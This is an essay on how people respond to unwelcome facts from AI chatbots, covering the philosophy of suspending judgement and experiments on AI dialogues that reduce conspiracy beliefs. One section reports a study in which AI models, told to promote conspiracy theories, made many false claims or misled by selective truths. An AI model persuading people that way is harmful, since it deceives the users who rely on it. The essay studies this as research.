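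The ancient sceptics made suspending judgement a way of life. They called themselves investigators, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* describes their most controversial ambition as a life without belief. According to Sextus Empiricus, who left the fullest account of the Pyrrhonian school, its members were skilled at finding an equal and opposing argument to every argument, which led them to suspend judgement and eventually to tranquillity. An investigation conducted this way seems unlikely ever to finish. A chatbot now gives anyone a version of this skill, since it can produce a fluent case against almost any finding in seconds. A user who asks for such a case after each unwelcome answer, and never considers how strong it is, can stay calm and undecided indefinitely.

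### Reasons to wait

An AI's answer alone is a poor basis for judgement because the user usually can't tell what evidence it relies on, but they can often find out quickly. For example, the Clark Center publishes each panellist's vote on tax cuts, so the user could compare the AI's summary with the votes.

A hasty verdict is also hard to take back. If he accepts the answer at once and tells his friends that he was wrong about tax cuts, he will be reluctant to tell them next week that the AI had misread the poll. If he decides at once that the AI is slanted, he will discount its later answers, including any that would have corrected him. The Victorian mathematician William Kingdon Clifford wrote in *The Ethics of Belief* that nobody who holds a strong belief on one side of a question, or even wishes to hold one, can investigate it as fairly as a person in real doubt.

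The user's state of mind matters too. McGrath describes a tired person comparing two insurance plans at midnight, with no need to choose before the following evening. She has good reason to wait until morning even though no new evidence will arrive overnight. Similarly, a man who has just read that one of his deepest beliefs is false might sensibly wait until he can consider the question without getting angry.

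These reasons don't last indefinitely. In another of McGrath's cases, borrowed from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, a patient has fair grounds for thinking that some spots on her skin are harmless, but the results of a definitive test will arrive in a few days, so she should wait for them. No such test is coming for whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and most of the evidence is already available. The supporter therefore has reason to wait only about as long as it takes him to sleep on the answer and read some of that evidence.

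### When a mistake would wrong someone

Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that inferring from a diner's race that they will tip badly can wrong the diner, even if the statistics support the belief. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, published the same year, she also argues that moral stakes can raise the standard of evidence for a justified belief. Philosophers call this view *moral encroachment*, and Basu is one of its leading defenders. Suppose that 90% confidence is normally enough for belief, and that a sister is 95% sure, on the evidence, that her brother committed a crime. If the harm of wrongly believing it raises the bar to 99%, she should suspend judgement.

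Georgi Gardiner objects to moral encroachment, arguing that philosophers can explain what is wrong with such beliefs without changing the standard of evidence. The fault may lie in what the believer fails to understand, such as why the averages differ. James Fritz raises a different problem. If someone offered a large donation to charity in return for a belief, the good it would do would not be evidence that the belief was true, so defenders of moral encroachment have to explain why the moral considerations they cite are any different. He thinks they can when the danger comes from acting on a false belief, but not when the belief itself is supposed to be morally wrong.

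Deferring judgement on moral grounds doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Meylan, in *What do we do when we suspend judgement*, notes that if suspending judgement is a mental action, the seriousness of a possible error is naturally a reason for doing it. McGrath similarly separates suspending judgement, which practical reasons can justify, from holding a neutral opinion of the evidence, which they can't. The sister can put off her verdict because a mistake would be terrible, and still weigh the evidence as a stranger would.

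The argument applies less to most of the answers considered so far, because Basu's main cases are beliefs about particular people. A person who concludes that a tax cut lost revenue wrongs nobody by thinking so. Where the stakes do matter, a person should consider the harm from either mistake. The tenants' organiser should weigh the harm to her members if she wrongly abandons rent control against the harm to people who can't find an apartment if she wrongly defends it.

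### Choices that cannot wait

Clifford tells of a shipowner who talked himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sent it to sea full of emigrants, and collected the insurance when it sank. He held that the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it sound on the evidence before him. Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. When a busy man says he has no time to study a question, Clifford replies, "Then he should have no time to believe." Under this rule, it is equally wrong for a user to accept an AI's answer unchecked and to hold a conviction they have never checked.

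The American philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that some choices between beliefs cannot be put off. He called a choice a *genuine option* if it is living (both beliefs have some appeal to the person), forced (the person cannot avoid choosing) and momentous (the stakes are high, and the chance may not return). When the evidence cannot decide a genuine option, he argued, a person's feelings may and must decide it, because leaving the question open is also a choice and also risks missing the truth. He compared this to a man who puts off proposing indefinitely because he isn't certain how the marriage would turn out, and so loses the marriage as surely as if he had decided against it.

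Few unwelcome facts from an AI meet James's conditions. Budget records and economic studies can do much to settle whether a tax cut raised revenue, so James does not allow the tax cut's supporter to decide by his feelings. The observant Jew has a better claim to do so, because whether to live by his faith is a living, forced and momentous question for him, and the evidence may never settle it. He can still keep Passover while leaving open the separate question of how many people left Egypt.

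A person can usually meet a deadline without settling what she believes. A legislator who has to vote on a tax bill on Tuesday can vote on her best estimate and keep the question open. Clifford accepted that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, partly because acting produces new evidence. James's warning still applies after the vote. If she defers judgement on whether tax cuts pay for themselves but votes for the next ten years as though they do, deferring has had the same effect as rejecting the AI's answer.

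### Deferral as a polite refusal

McGrath gives the example of a politician who suspends judgement on climate change, perhaps without realising why, to avoid feeling pressure to act against his donors' wishes. By McGrath's definition this is real suspension, and the politician is to blame for it.

Research on information avoidance suggests that motives like his are common. In their review *Information Avoidance* (2017), Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein say that people actively avoid information when they know it is available and would pass it up even if it were free. For example, investors look at their portfolios less often when markets fall, and most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, do not take the genetic test for it. People can also see the information and then ignore it, explain it away or forget it. In an experiment by Jeremy Frimer,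 Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl (2017), most participants on each side of the debate over same-sex marriage gave up a chance to win extra money to avoid reading the other side's views.

Not wanting to know can be reasonable. *Homo Ignorans* (Hertwig and Engel, 2016) sets out the purposes that deliberate ignorance can serve, including fairness. For example, orchestras have candidates audition behind a screen so that the judges hear only the playing. The screen hides facts that are irrelevant to how well someone plays, but a tax-cut supporter who won't look at revenue figures is ignoring the facts most relevant to his belief.

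Someone who wants to know whether they are deferring or refusing can start by naming what would settle the matter. "I'll change my mind if the official revenue estimates show a loss" is a condition that could be met, unlike "when the experts stop arguing." The condition should also bear on whether the answer is true, since, as McGrath notes, people can put off judgement until a cult leader tells them to judge, or until they feel like it.

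A person who defers judgement then has to look for evidence. Friedman's detective shows that someone can keep a question open without working on it, but he had already followed every lead he could think of, so his case doesn't excuse someone who has left a link unopened for a month.

Someone who defers judgement on an unwelcome answer can't easily be sure that she would also have waited if the answer had been welcome. Suppose an AI gives a user 100 answers about politics, 50 welcome and 50 unwelcome, with 5 wrong in each group. She accepts the welcome answers and checks the unwelcome ones thoroughly enough to find all 5 mistakes. Although she checked honestly, the 5 false answers she still believes all favour her side. If she also checked 10 of the welcome answers at random, she would find one mistake on average and learn that the AI errs in her favour too.

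### Does checking change what people believe?

In *Chat but Verify*, Mengqi (Maggie) Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment with 477 people to test whether a tool for checking an AI's answers makes people trust false answers less. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

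The assistant was either highly conversational or less so. Participants also had one of four setups for checking the answer: none, a small icon warning of possible mistakes, a button they had to click before continuing, or an optional button. If the eight groups were of similar size, each had about 60 people.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a chatty assistant was less likely to bring to mind the common assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. The warning icon lowered trust only among people who clicked to check, which nearly half did when clicking was optional.

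Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, although the compulsory button partly addresses this problem. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false, so the experiment cannot show whether checking made people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious of everything. An AI's unwelcome answer may well be true, in which case a good check should raise the user's trust. Beliefs about ginger are also rarely core values, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether someone would click the button when a core value was at risk.

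Checking with another AI may make people worse at judging facts on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, and discussed their judgements with an AI. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small and did not concern core values, but it is a reason to do some of the checking unaided.

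Few experiments with AI offer "undecided" as a separate answer. Researchers more often ask people to rate their belief on a scale, where a middle rating could mean that someone is waiting for evidence, finds the evidence balanced, or doesn't care. Little is known about how often people defer judgement after an unwelcome answer from an AI, or how many of them ever return to the question.

### The organiser's nine days

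Suppose the tenants' organiser is due to speak at a city council hearing in nine days, in favour of extending rent control to newer buildings. She asks an AI about the extension, and it tells her that most economists think rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, that the evidence supports them, and that the extension would therefore leave renters worse off. She is angry, so that evening she only writes down what would change her mind. She would ask the council for something different if she became more than 60% sure that the extension would shrink the supply of rental housing.

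The next morning she splits the answer into three claims, about economists' opinions, supply, and whether renters lose overall. She opens the AI's links to see whether they support each one. She starts with this check because it takes only a few minutes and could show that the AI had misread its sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) evaluates AI systems the same way, breaking each response into small units and comparing them with the sources it cites.

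She then goes to the original evidence. The Clark Center's votes settle the first claim well enough. On supply, she reads the San Francisco study to check how landlords there cut the rental housing they offered. Part of the loss came from converting apartments into condominiums for sale, which may be easier in small old buildings than in the ones her council has in mind. Existing tenants there gained, so the AI's third claim depends on how one weighs their gains against other renters' losses, which evidence alone can't settle.

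Next she calls a housing researcher who shares her politics and asks what an honest supporter of rent control would have to concede. She can't easily dismiss this researcher as biased toward landlords. After the call, she goes back to the AI in a new conversation, doesn't mention her job, and asks for the best evidence against its first answer. For comparison, she runs the same checks on a claim it made last month that she was pleased to hear.

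By the sixth day she is 85% sure that the extension would reduce supply. She hasn't read one long report by a tenants' group, but she thinks it could at most halve the odds. A probability of 85% is odds of 17 to 3, and halving them gives 17 to 6, or about 74%. That is still above 60%, so the report can't change what she asks for, and she has no reason to keep deferring. At the hearing she supports the extension on condition that the city restricts conversions and allows more building.

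If she had reached only 55%, with useful checks still to make, she would have had to speak anyway. She could have made her original case, told the council she was unsure about supply, and set a date to revisit the evidence.

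## How far do people accept AI facts they did not want?

Until recently, many psychologists would have called the tenants' organiser unusual and expected most people to avoid accepting an unwelcome fact. Conspiracy theories were a standard example. Popular accounts hold that believing in a secret plot satisfies a need for control or certainty, or ties the believer to a group, and that believers protect the belief by ignoring evidence against it. If so, an AI that contradicts them should do little to change their minds.

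### Eight minutes with a chatbot

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who leaned towards believing the theory and randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or a neutral topic with the AI. For the first group, they gave the AI the participant's reasons and rating and told it to argue the participant out of the theory. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

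In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else. In the second, which used a slightly different procedure, the difference was 12.3 points. After the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory rated it below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the others. The researchers contacted the participants again ten days and two months later, and average belief had not measurably risen. Even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the difference would have been 12.7 points.

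Most participants accepted the AI's case only in part. Judging from the figures, the average rating in the first experiment fell from about 82 to about 65, still on the believing side. If those slider ratings are read as probabilities, which is a stretch, participants treated the AI's case as about two and a half times as likely if the theory was false as if it was true. The tax-cut supporter in the Bayesian example used a factor of 9.9 for his AI's answer, which would have lowered a rating of 82 to about 32. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton called the study an important step but disputed that it undermined the older theories. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry after they eat it.

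The result most relevant to core values is that the AI reduced belief less among people who, before the conversation, had rated the theory as more important to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world. At the top of the scale, the reduction was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). A different method in the same paper gave higher estimates for people who called their theory "extremely important", with a median of about 10 points. People who care deeply about a belief therefore seem to change their minds less, but probably still do to some extent. The AI also reduced belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by 10.6 points, and these theories are closer to political identity than most. But a person can consider a theory very important without treating it as part of who they are, so the importance rating is only a rough stand-in for a core value.

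All these figures come from the original analysis, which has since needed correcting, so they may not be exact, though the main finding looks safe. *Science*, which published the study, formally warned readers in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had put stray rows into the public data. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026 they added corrected files to the study's public archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from* (2024), which now lists 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 reported in the paper. The archive's summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist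 Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### When few facts are available

An AI can draw on decades of rebuttals when it argues about the Moon landings, but it has much less to use in the week after a shooting. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same kind of conversation, held within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, already suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed it with an AI that tried to talk them out of it, some read a list of the known facts, and some discussed an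 unrelated topic with the AI.

Talking to the AI lowered belief in theories about the Trump shooting by 7.0 points and about Kirk's death by 7.5, compared with the unrelated conversation. These effects were roughly half the size of the effect on older theories. The AI also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so answering a person's own reasons seems to help more than facts alone. Republicans initially believed the theories more strongly, but there was no reliable sign that the AI moved them more or less than other people.

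In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on evidence than it had with older theories and more often advised caution because so little was known. Participants became less sure there was a plot but did not trust the official explanation more, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one. Some may have moved towards deferring judgement rather than accepting that there was no plot, but a rating scale can't show this. After Kirk's death, when officials had said more, trust in the official account rose by about 5 points.

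### Does it matter that the messenger is an AI?

Two studies found no evidence that chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs because people see them as AI. The AI label might have helped if people thought machines were neutral, or found it less embarrassing to lose an argument to one. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested the label with 955 people. The same AI argued against each person's belief, but the researchers introduced it to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Both versions reduced belief, with no significant difference between them. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* also compared an AI label with a human one, and reports in its subtitle that the chatbots worked "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". The studies differ on whether the AI label makes a chatbot less persuasive.

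The content of the conversation seems to explain more. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. In a summary of this research, Costello and Rabb's team identify relevant facts and evidence as the key factor.

The effect of unwelcome facts may depend on how people receive them. WashU (2026) describes an experiment by Betsy Sinclair and colleagues with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 election. Some read a short AI-written article that warned them about a false rumour, such as one about voting machines, and then everyone read a persuasive article promoting it. The warning lowered belief in the rumour by 0.55 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect had shrunk a week later. The effects of the conspiracy conversations faded less, although the two designs differ in so many ways that the back-and-forth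 may not be the reason.

### The same persuasion in the other direction

If facts persuade people, convincing falsehoods might too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told an AI to argue either for it or against it. They allowed the AI to lie in three of the experiments and told it to use only accurate arguments in the other. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, and how many of the AI's factual claims were false when it argued for the theory.

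| AI model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, arguing for a theory worked about as well as arguing against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the AI misled people about as effectively as it informed them. In the first experiment, participants also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger.

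The researchers had chosen the AI's side at random, so its position was no evidence about the theory. Only the facts it cited could be evidence, and participants had no quick way to check them. Participants in the 2024 study ended up closer to the truth, but largely because the researchers had assigned the AI a side that was usually right. Accepting an AI's unwelcome answer therefore doesn't by itself show good judgement.

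Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. After a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. One model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

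The participants in this experiment were undecided, so neither answer was especially unwelcome, and the results can't show how committed people respond to being misled. A believer might accept false evidence for a theory more readily than true evidence against it, or might already be so confident in the theory that false evidence could add little.

### Left- and right-leaning fact-checkers

An ordinary user is more likely to ask whether a news story is true than to debate a conspiracy theory. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) studied this with 705 American adults and two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. The left-leaning bot could search only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-wing principles. The right-leaning bot was set up the same way with right-leaning outlets and right-wing principles. Before using a bot, participants saw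 examples of its sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Both bots also had to cite fact-checking organisations where possible.

Each person first rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured one party while the rest favoured the other. People then discussed each headline with a bot and rated it again. The bot opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and offered sources. The 412 people in the first study used one bot for four headlines and a second bot for the other four. In the second study, 293 people chose one bot and used it for every headline.

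| Bot's verdict | Change in trust in true headlines (study 1, study 2) | Change in trust in false headlines (study 1, study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

When a bot misjudged a true headline, people's trust in that headline fell about as much as it rose when the bot judged it correctly. A bot that misjudged half the true headlines would therefore have left average trust in them almost unchanged. People were somewhat less swayed when a bot wrongly endorsed a false headline, but their trust in the headline still rose. Most people ended up better informed because the bots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot, the study and the type of headline.

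When a bot answered "unverifiable", people usually trusted the headline less, whether it was true or false. The exception was true headlines in the second study, which people trusted slightly more. Not all of these changes were statistically significant. People may therefore treat "unverifiable" as a weaker form of "false", even though it is meant to leave the question open. Trusting a story less can be reasonable when nobody can confirm it, but it is unfortunate when the story is true.

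The bot's politics made little difference. They mattered only in the first study, and only when the bot checked a true headline that was far from the participant's own politics. In those cases, correctly rating the headline true raised trust less if the participant also saw the bot as politically distant than if they saw it as closer to the middle. In He and colleagues' model, when a headline is four points from someone's politics on a seven-point scale, each additional point of political distance between that person and the bot reduces the gain in trust by about 0.1.

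This narrow case is also the closest to an unwelcome fact. When a left-leaning bot tells a conservative that a story favourable to Democrats is true, he has reason to dislike both the message and the bot. He accepts the message less, but still tends to accept some of it.

In the second study, the slant of the headline had its own effect, but the direction is unclear. He et al. write that trust in false headlines fell less when the headlines suited the participant. However, they measured political distance, so the positive coefficient they report would mean the opposite, that trust fell less when the headlines did not suit the participant.

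Both studies also lacked a group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, so some of the change might have happened anyway. That can't explain most of the change, because trust in the same kind of headline rose or fell according to the bot's verdict. A more serious limitation for this question is that someone can accept that one headline about their party was false and keep every belief they had about the party.

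### What makes people more likely to accept an answer

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and confidence of an AI's answers. Their 304 American participants judged factual claims and matters of opinion, read an AI response, and judged them again. Detailed responses contained more citations, separate facts and statistics than brief ones. To vary confidence, the researchers used hedges such as "might" or assertions such as "clearly" and "proven".

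People's beliefs changed most after detailed answers given with medium confidence. Very confident answers also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but fewer people changed sides. This may be because someone who disagrees takes "without a doubt" as a sign that the AI has overlooked something, though the experiment didn't test this. The detailed answers combined citations, facts and statistics, so the experiment can't show which of these affected people's beliefs.

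In a study by Wu and colleagues, a surprising number of judgements moved away from what the AI had said, often because people had misunderstood which side it was on. These shifts were also more common when the AI sounded unsure. Some apparent doubt about AI systems may therefore be just misreading. The study is less informative about deferring judgement, because participants could not set the slider to exactly 50%.

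The number of facts may matter even more than how the AI presents them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude from several lines of research that AI persuades mainly by providing a lot of relevant evidence. In three of their experiments, the AI made an average of 12 to 13 checkable claims about the theory per conversation. Few people could verify that many before replying, and a participant who could answer one might still have been impressed by the others.

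Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its persuasive effect by about two-thirds when it argued for a theory, partly because it sometimes refused or ended up arguing the opposite. The instruction did not significantly reduce its effect when it argued against a theory, perhaps because inventing evidence does little to help an AI defend a true conclusion.

More false claims did not reliably mean more persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro made the highest share of false claims when promoting theories, yet it moved people less than Claude Opus 4.6, which made the lowest share of the three models that complied with the request. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but results within the GPT-4o experiments were similar. When GPT-4o promoted a theory and was free to lie, belief still rose by about 11 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations. It did this by choosing suggestive truths and leaving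 out their context. A user could therefore confirm that every sentence of an answer is correct and still come away with a false conclusion.

Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more readily, in either direction, while frequent users changed theirs less readily. Political identification, conservatism and religiosity had no reliable association with how much people changed their views. This is some evidence that no political or religious group is unusually closed to AI facts, at least on theories its members were already unsure about. Beliefs about the particular AI can also matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people rated a chatbot as less persuasive when researchers had led them to see it as politically biased.

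### Changing a belief, an attitude or a value

Reports that an AI "changed people's minds" usually mean that it changed a factual belief. The tax-cut supporter could accept that the tax cut will lose revenue without changing his attitude to it, meaning how far he favours or opposes it, or his core value that people are entitled to what they earn. He might also turn against this tax cut without caring any less about low taxes.

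Few of the experiments described here measured more than one of these. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, measured both beliefs and attitudes among 1,224 people. After a conversation with an AI, participants believed the theories less, and those who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews became more favourable towards them. Belief and attitude may be unusually closely linked in this case, because the theories accuse Jews of wrongdoing and a person who stops believing the accusation loses a reason for hostility. By contrast, the effect of a tax cut on revenue is a much smaller part of why someone favours the cut.

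After Kirk's assassination, by contrast, Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that the conversations reduced belief in a conspiracy but had no effect on support for political violence. Hardly anyone in any group supported violence to begin with, so support had little room to fall, and the result doesn't show that attitudes resist facts.

The same team also tested whether the conversations changed people's general outlook. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property. Participants who had earlier discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. A month after the Kirk experiment, the team asked about a recent attack on a church in Michigan. The conversations had not significantly changed suspicions about that attack, although participants scored 3.3 points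 lower on general conspiracy beliefs. A lasting change in outlook would make these experiments more relevant to values, but the evidence for one is mixed.

What people say in public can also change separately from what they believe. In the last of the 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracies, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the AI had argued against it, but when the AI had argued for it, the rise was under 9 points for every model and not statistically significant. People whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side showed the same difference. Some members of a party might therefore stop repeating that tax cuts pay for themselves but still believe it. Others might change their minds without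 saying so, particularly if the claim has become a mark of loyalty.

None of these outcomes is a core value. To find out whether an AI's facts affect core values, researchers could ask the tax-cut supporter, before and after the conversation, whether he would want lower taxes even if they reduced revenue. If his answer stayed the same but his estimate of the revenue changed, the AI would have corrected a premise without changing his value. If he became willing to consider the question for the first time, the conversation would have changed how he held the value. Neither change would appear on a scale that measures only how true people think a statement is.

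### From paid surveys to daily use

He and colleagues paid participants $4 for a session of about 20 minutes and required at least one exchange with the bot about every headline. Outside a study, a person who dislikes an answer can close the window, and Frimer, Skitka and Motyl's experiment on same-sex marriage suggests that many would. The AI experiments therefore show how people respond when they listen to an AI, but provide much less evidence about how often they would choose to listen.

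Participants also don't usually choose which AI they talk to. When He and colleagues let participants choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. In that study, correct verdicts still affected trust, so choosing a bot that shares their politics doesn't prevent people from learning. The choice could matter more if that bot were less accurate or avoided stories its users dislike.

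The AI's instructions are another difference. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade, and in the 2024 study they also gave it the participant's reasons in advance. A person who asks a chatbot about rent control at home is using a system that hasn't been told to persuade them, and it may raise the point once and drop it if they object. Such details can change the result. He and colleagues contrast their study with one by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), who showed people screenshots of answers from ChatGPT without web search. The answers did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true.

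There is less support for the worry that paid participants are unusually attentive or obliging. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated their experiment with people from a survey company known for inattentive respondents, and belief still fell by 11 points. Participants might also guess what the researchers hope for and adjust their ratings to match. The 2026 team cites evidence that this is not a meaningful problem in online experiments, and points out that it would have affected beliefs and sharing equally, but the results for the two differed.

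An anonymous survey measures what people are willing to believe when they face almost none of the social consequences that often follow a change of mind. Nobody the participant knows will see the new rating. Outside the survey, the tenants' organiser would have to explain herself to members who trusted her, and the observant Jew might have to tell his family.

Daily use could also make AI more influential than these experiments suggest. The conversations lasted minutes, while a regular user may return to a subject dozens of times, and small changes might accumulate. But frequent users were harder to persuade, which suggests the opposite. People may become wary of AI as they use it, or those who are hard to persuade may feel safer using it. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI often, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

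## Why do people doubt the system instead?

A person who dislikes an AI's answer can keep their belief by deciding that the AI is unreliable. Psychologists call this *source derogation*, lowering one's opinion of the messenger because of the message. It is often easier than changing the belief. The tax-cut supporter, for example, can decide that ChatGPT leans left instead of accepting that tax cuts lose revenue and rethinking a position he has defended for years.

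### Getting rid of the discomfort

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that clashing beliefs cause an unpleasant tension, which people try to relieve. The supporter believes that tax cuts pay for themselves and that the AI is usually right, but the AI has contradicted him. He could give up either belief, add one that reconciles them, such as that the economists looked at too short a period, or decide that the question doesn't matter much. Festinger expected people to change whatever resists change least. The supporter's view of the AI is easier to change because far fewer of his other opinions depend on it than on his view of taxes.

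One of the theory's main experimental supports has weakened. In the classic experiments, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position. They supposedly moved further if they felt they had freely chosen to write it, because then they couldn't blame the experimenter for the clash. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. Writing the essay did change attitudes, but free choice made no significant difference. Festinger's theory predicts that difference, so the attitudes may have changed for a simpler reason, such as having to think up arguments for the other side.

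### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Discomfort explains why someone would want to doubt the AI, but not how they come to believe that it is wrong. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they also want to see themselves as objective. They reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might convince a neutral observer. What they want to believe affects which memories they search, which standards they apply and when they stop looking.

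Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed the last of these effects in 1992. They had students test their own saliva for a supposed enzyme condition with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant good health, and others believed it meant a higher risk of disease. The second group waited longer for the strip to change and were more likely to repeat the test. In related experiments, people who got an unwelcome result also rated the test as less accurate.

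The tax-cut supporter might go through the same steps with an AI. He reads its answer, dislikes it, and looks for something wrong with it. He remembers a screenshot of a chatbot refusing to praise a Republican, which seems to him a fair reason for distrust, so he stops looking. If the AI had agreed with him, he wouldn't have started looking, even though the screenshot would have been just as relevant.

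Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that the motive is often social. In what he calls *identity-protective cognition*, people assess evidence in a way that keeps them in good standing with a group they belong to. A single voter who is wrong about gun laws changes almost nothing, but he may face his friends' disapproval every week if he disagrees with all of them. The tenants' organiser would risk her members' trust if she told them that rent control reduces supply. She could call a chatbot biased without that risk, since none of her members would take its side.

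Kahan, with Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic, also gave 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and people who were good with numbers usually interpreted it correctly. For others, the same numbers showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. In this version, people who were good with numbers did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between the parties was widest among them. The researchers called this "motivated numeracy". If they were right, the users best able to check an AI's answers would also be the best at explaining them away.

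Later studies didn't support the claim that political bias grows with numeracy. Emil Persson and colleagues did not find this pattern in a preregistered replication in 2021, and neither did Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand in a 2023 study of a large probability sample of Americans. People may still protect their identities when they read evidence, but there is no good reason to think that people who are better with numbers do so more.

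### Facts that people refuse to use

People sometimes object to using a claim even when they don't dispute that it is true. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to imagine setting prices for home insurance. Participants were mostly willing to charge more in neighbourhoods with more fires. When they learned that the residents of the riskier neighbourhoods were mostly Black, many, especially liberals, refused to use the figures. Tetlock's team called such figures *forbidden base rates* (a base rate is how common something is in a group). Some participants learned about the racial pattern only after setting their prices. Liberals among them then tried to change the prices and became more willing to volunteer for causes that promote racial equality, as if to make up for what they had done.

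The same team asked Christians how the life of Jesus might have gone if ordinary events had turned out differently, for instance if Joseph had left Mary. Those who read the Bible literally were the most likely to reject the question and be angry at it. The observant Jew who asks an AI about the Exodus might react to some of its answers the same way. He would be objecting because he thinks it wrong to treat the Exodus as a hypothesis at all, not because he had weighed the archaeology and found it weak.

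Refusing to act on a statistic may be justified. An insurer that charges Black neighbourhoods more could be making families pay for the effects of past discrimination, and it can decline to do so without disputing the fire reports. But a user who is angry at an AI for giving a statistic can easily go from objecting to its use to denying that it is true, which is a different complaint. If the AI seems racist for mentioning the figure, the user may be tempted to conclude that it also got the figure wrong.

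### Are the doubters reasoning soundly?

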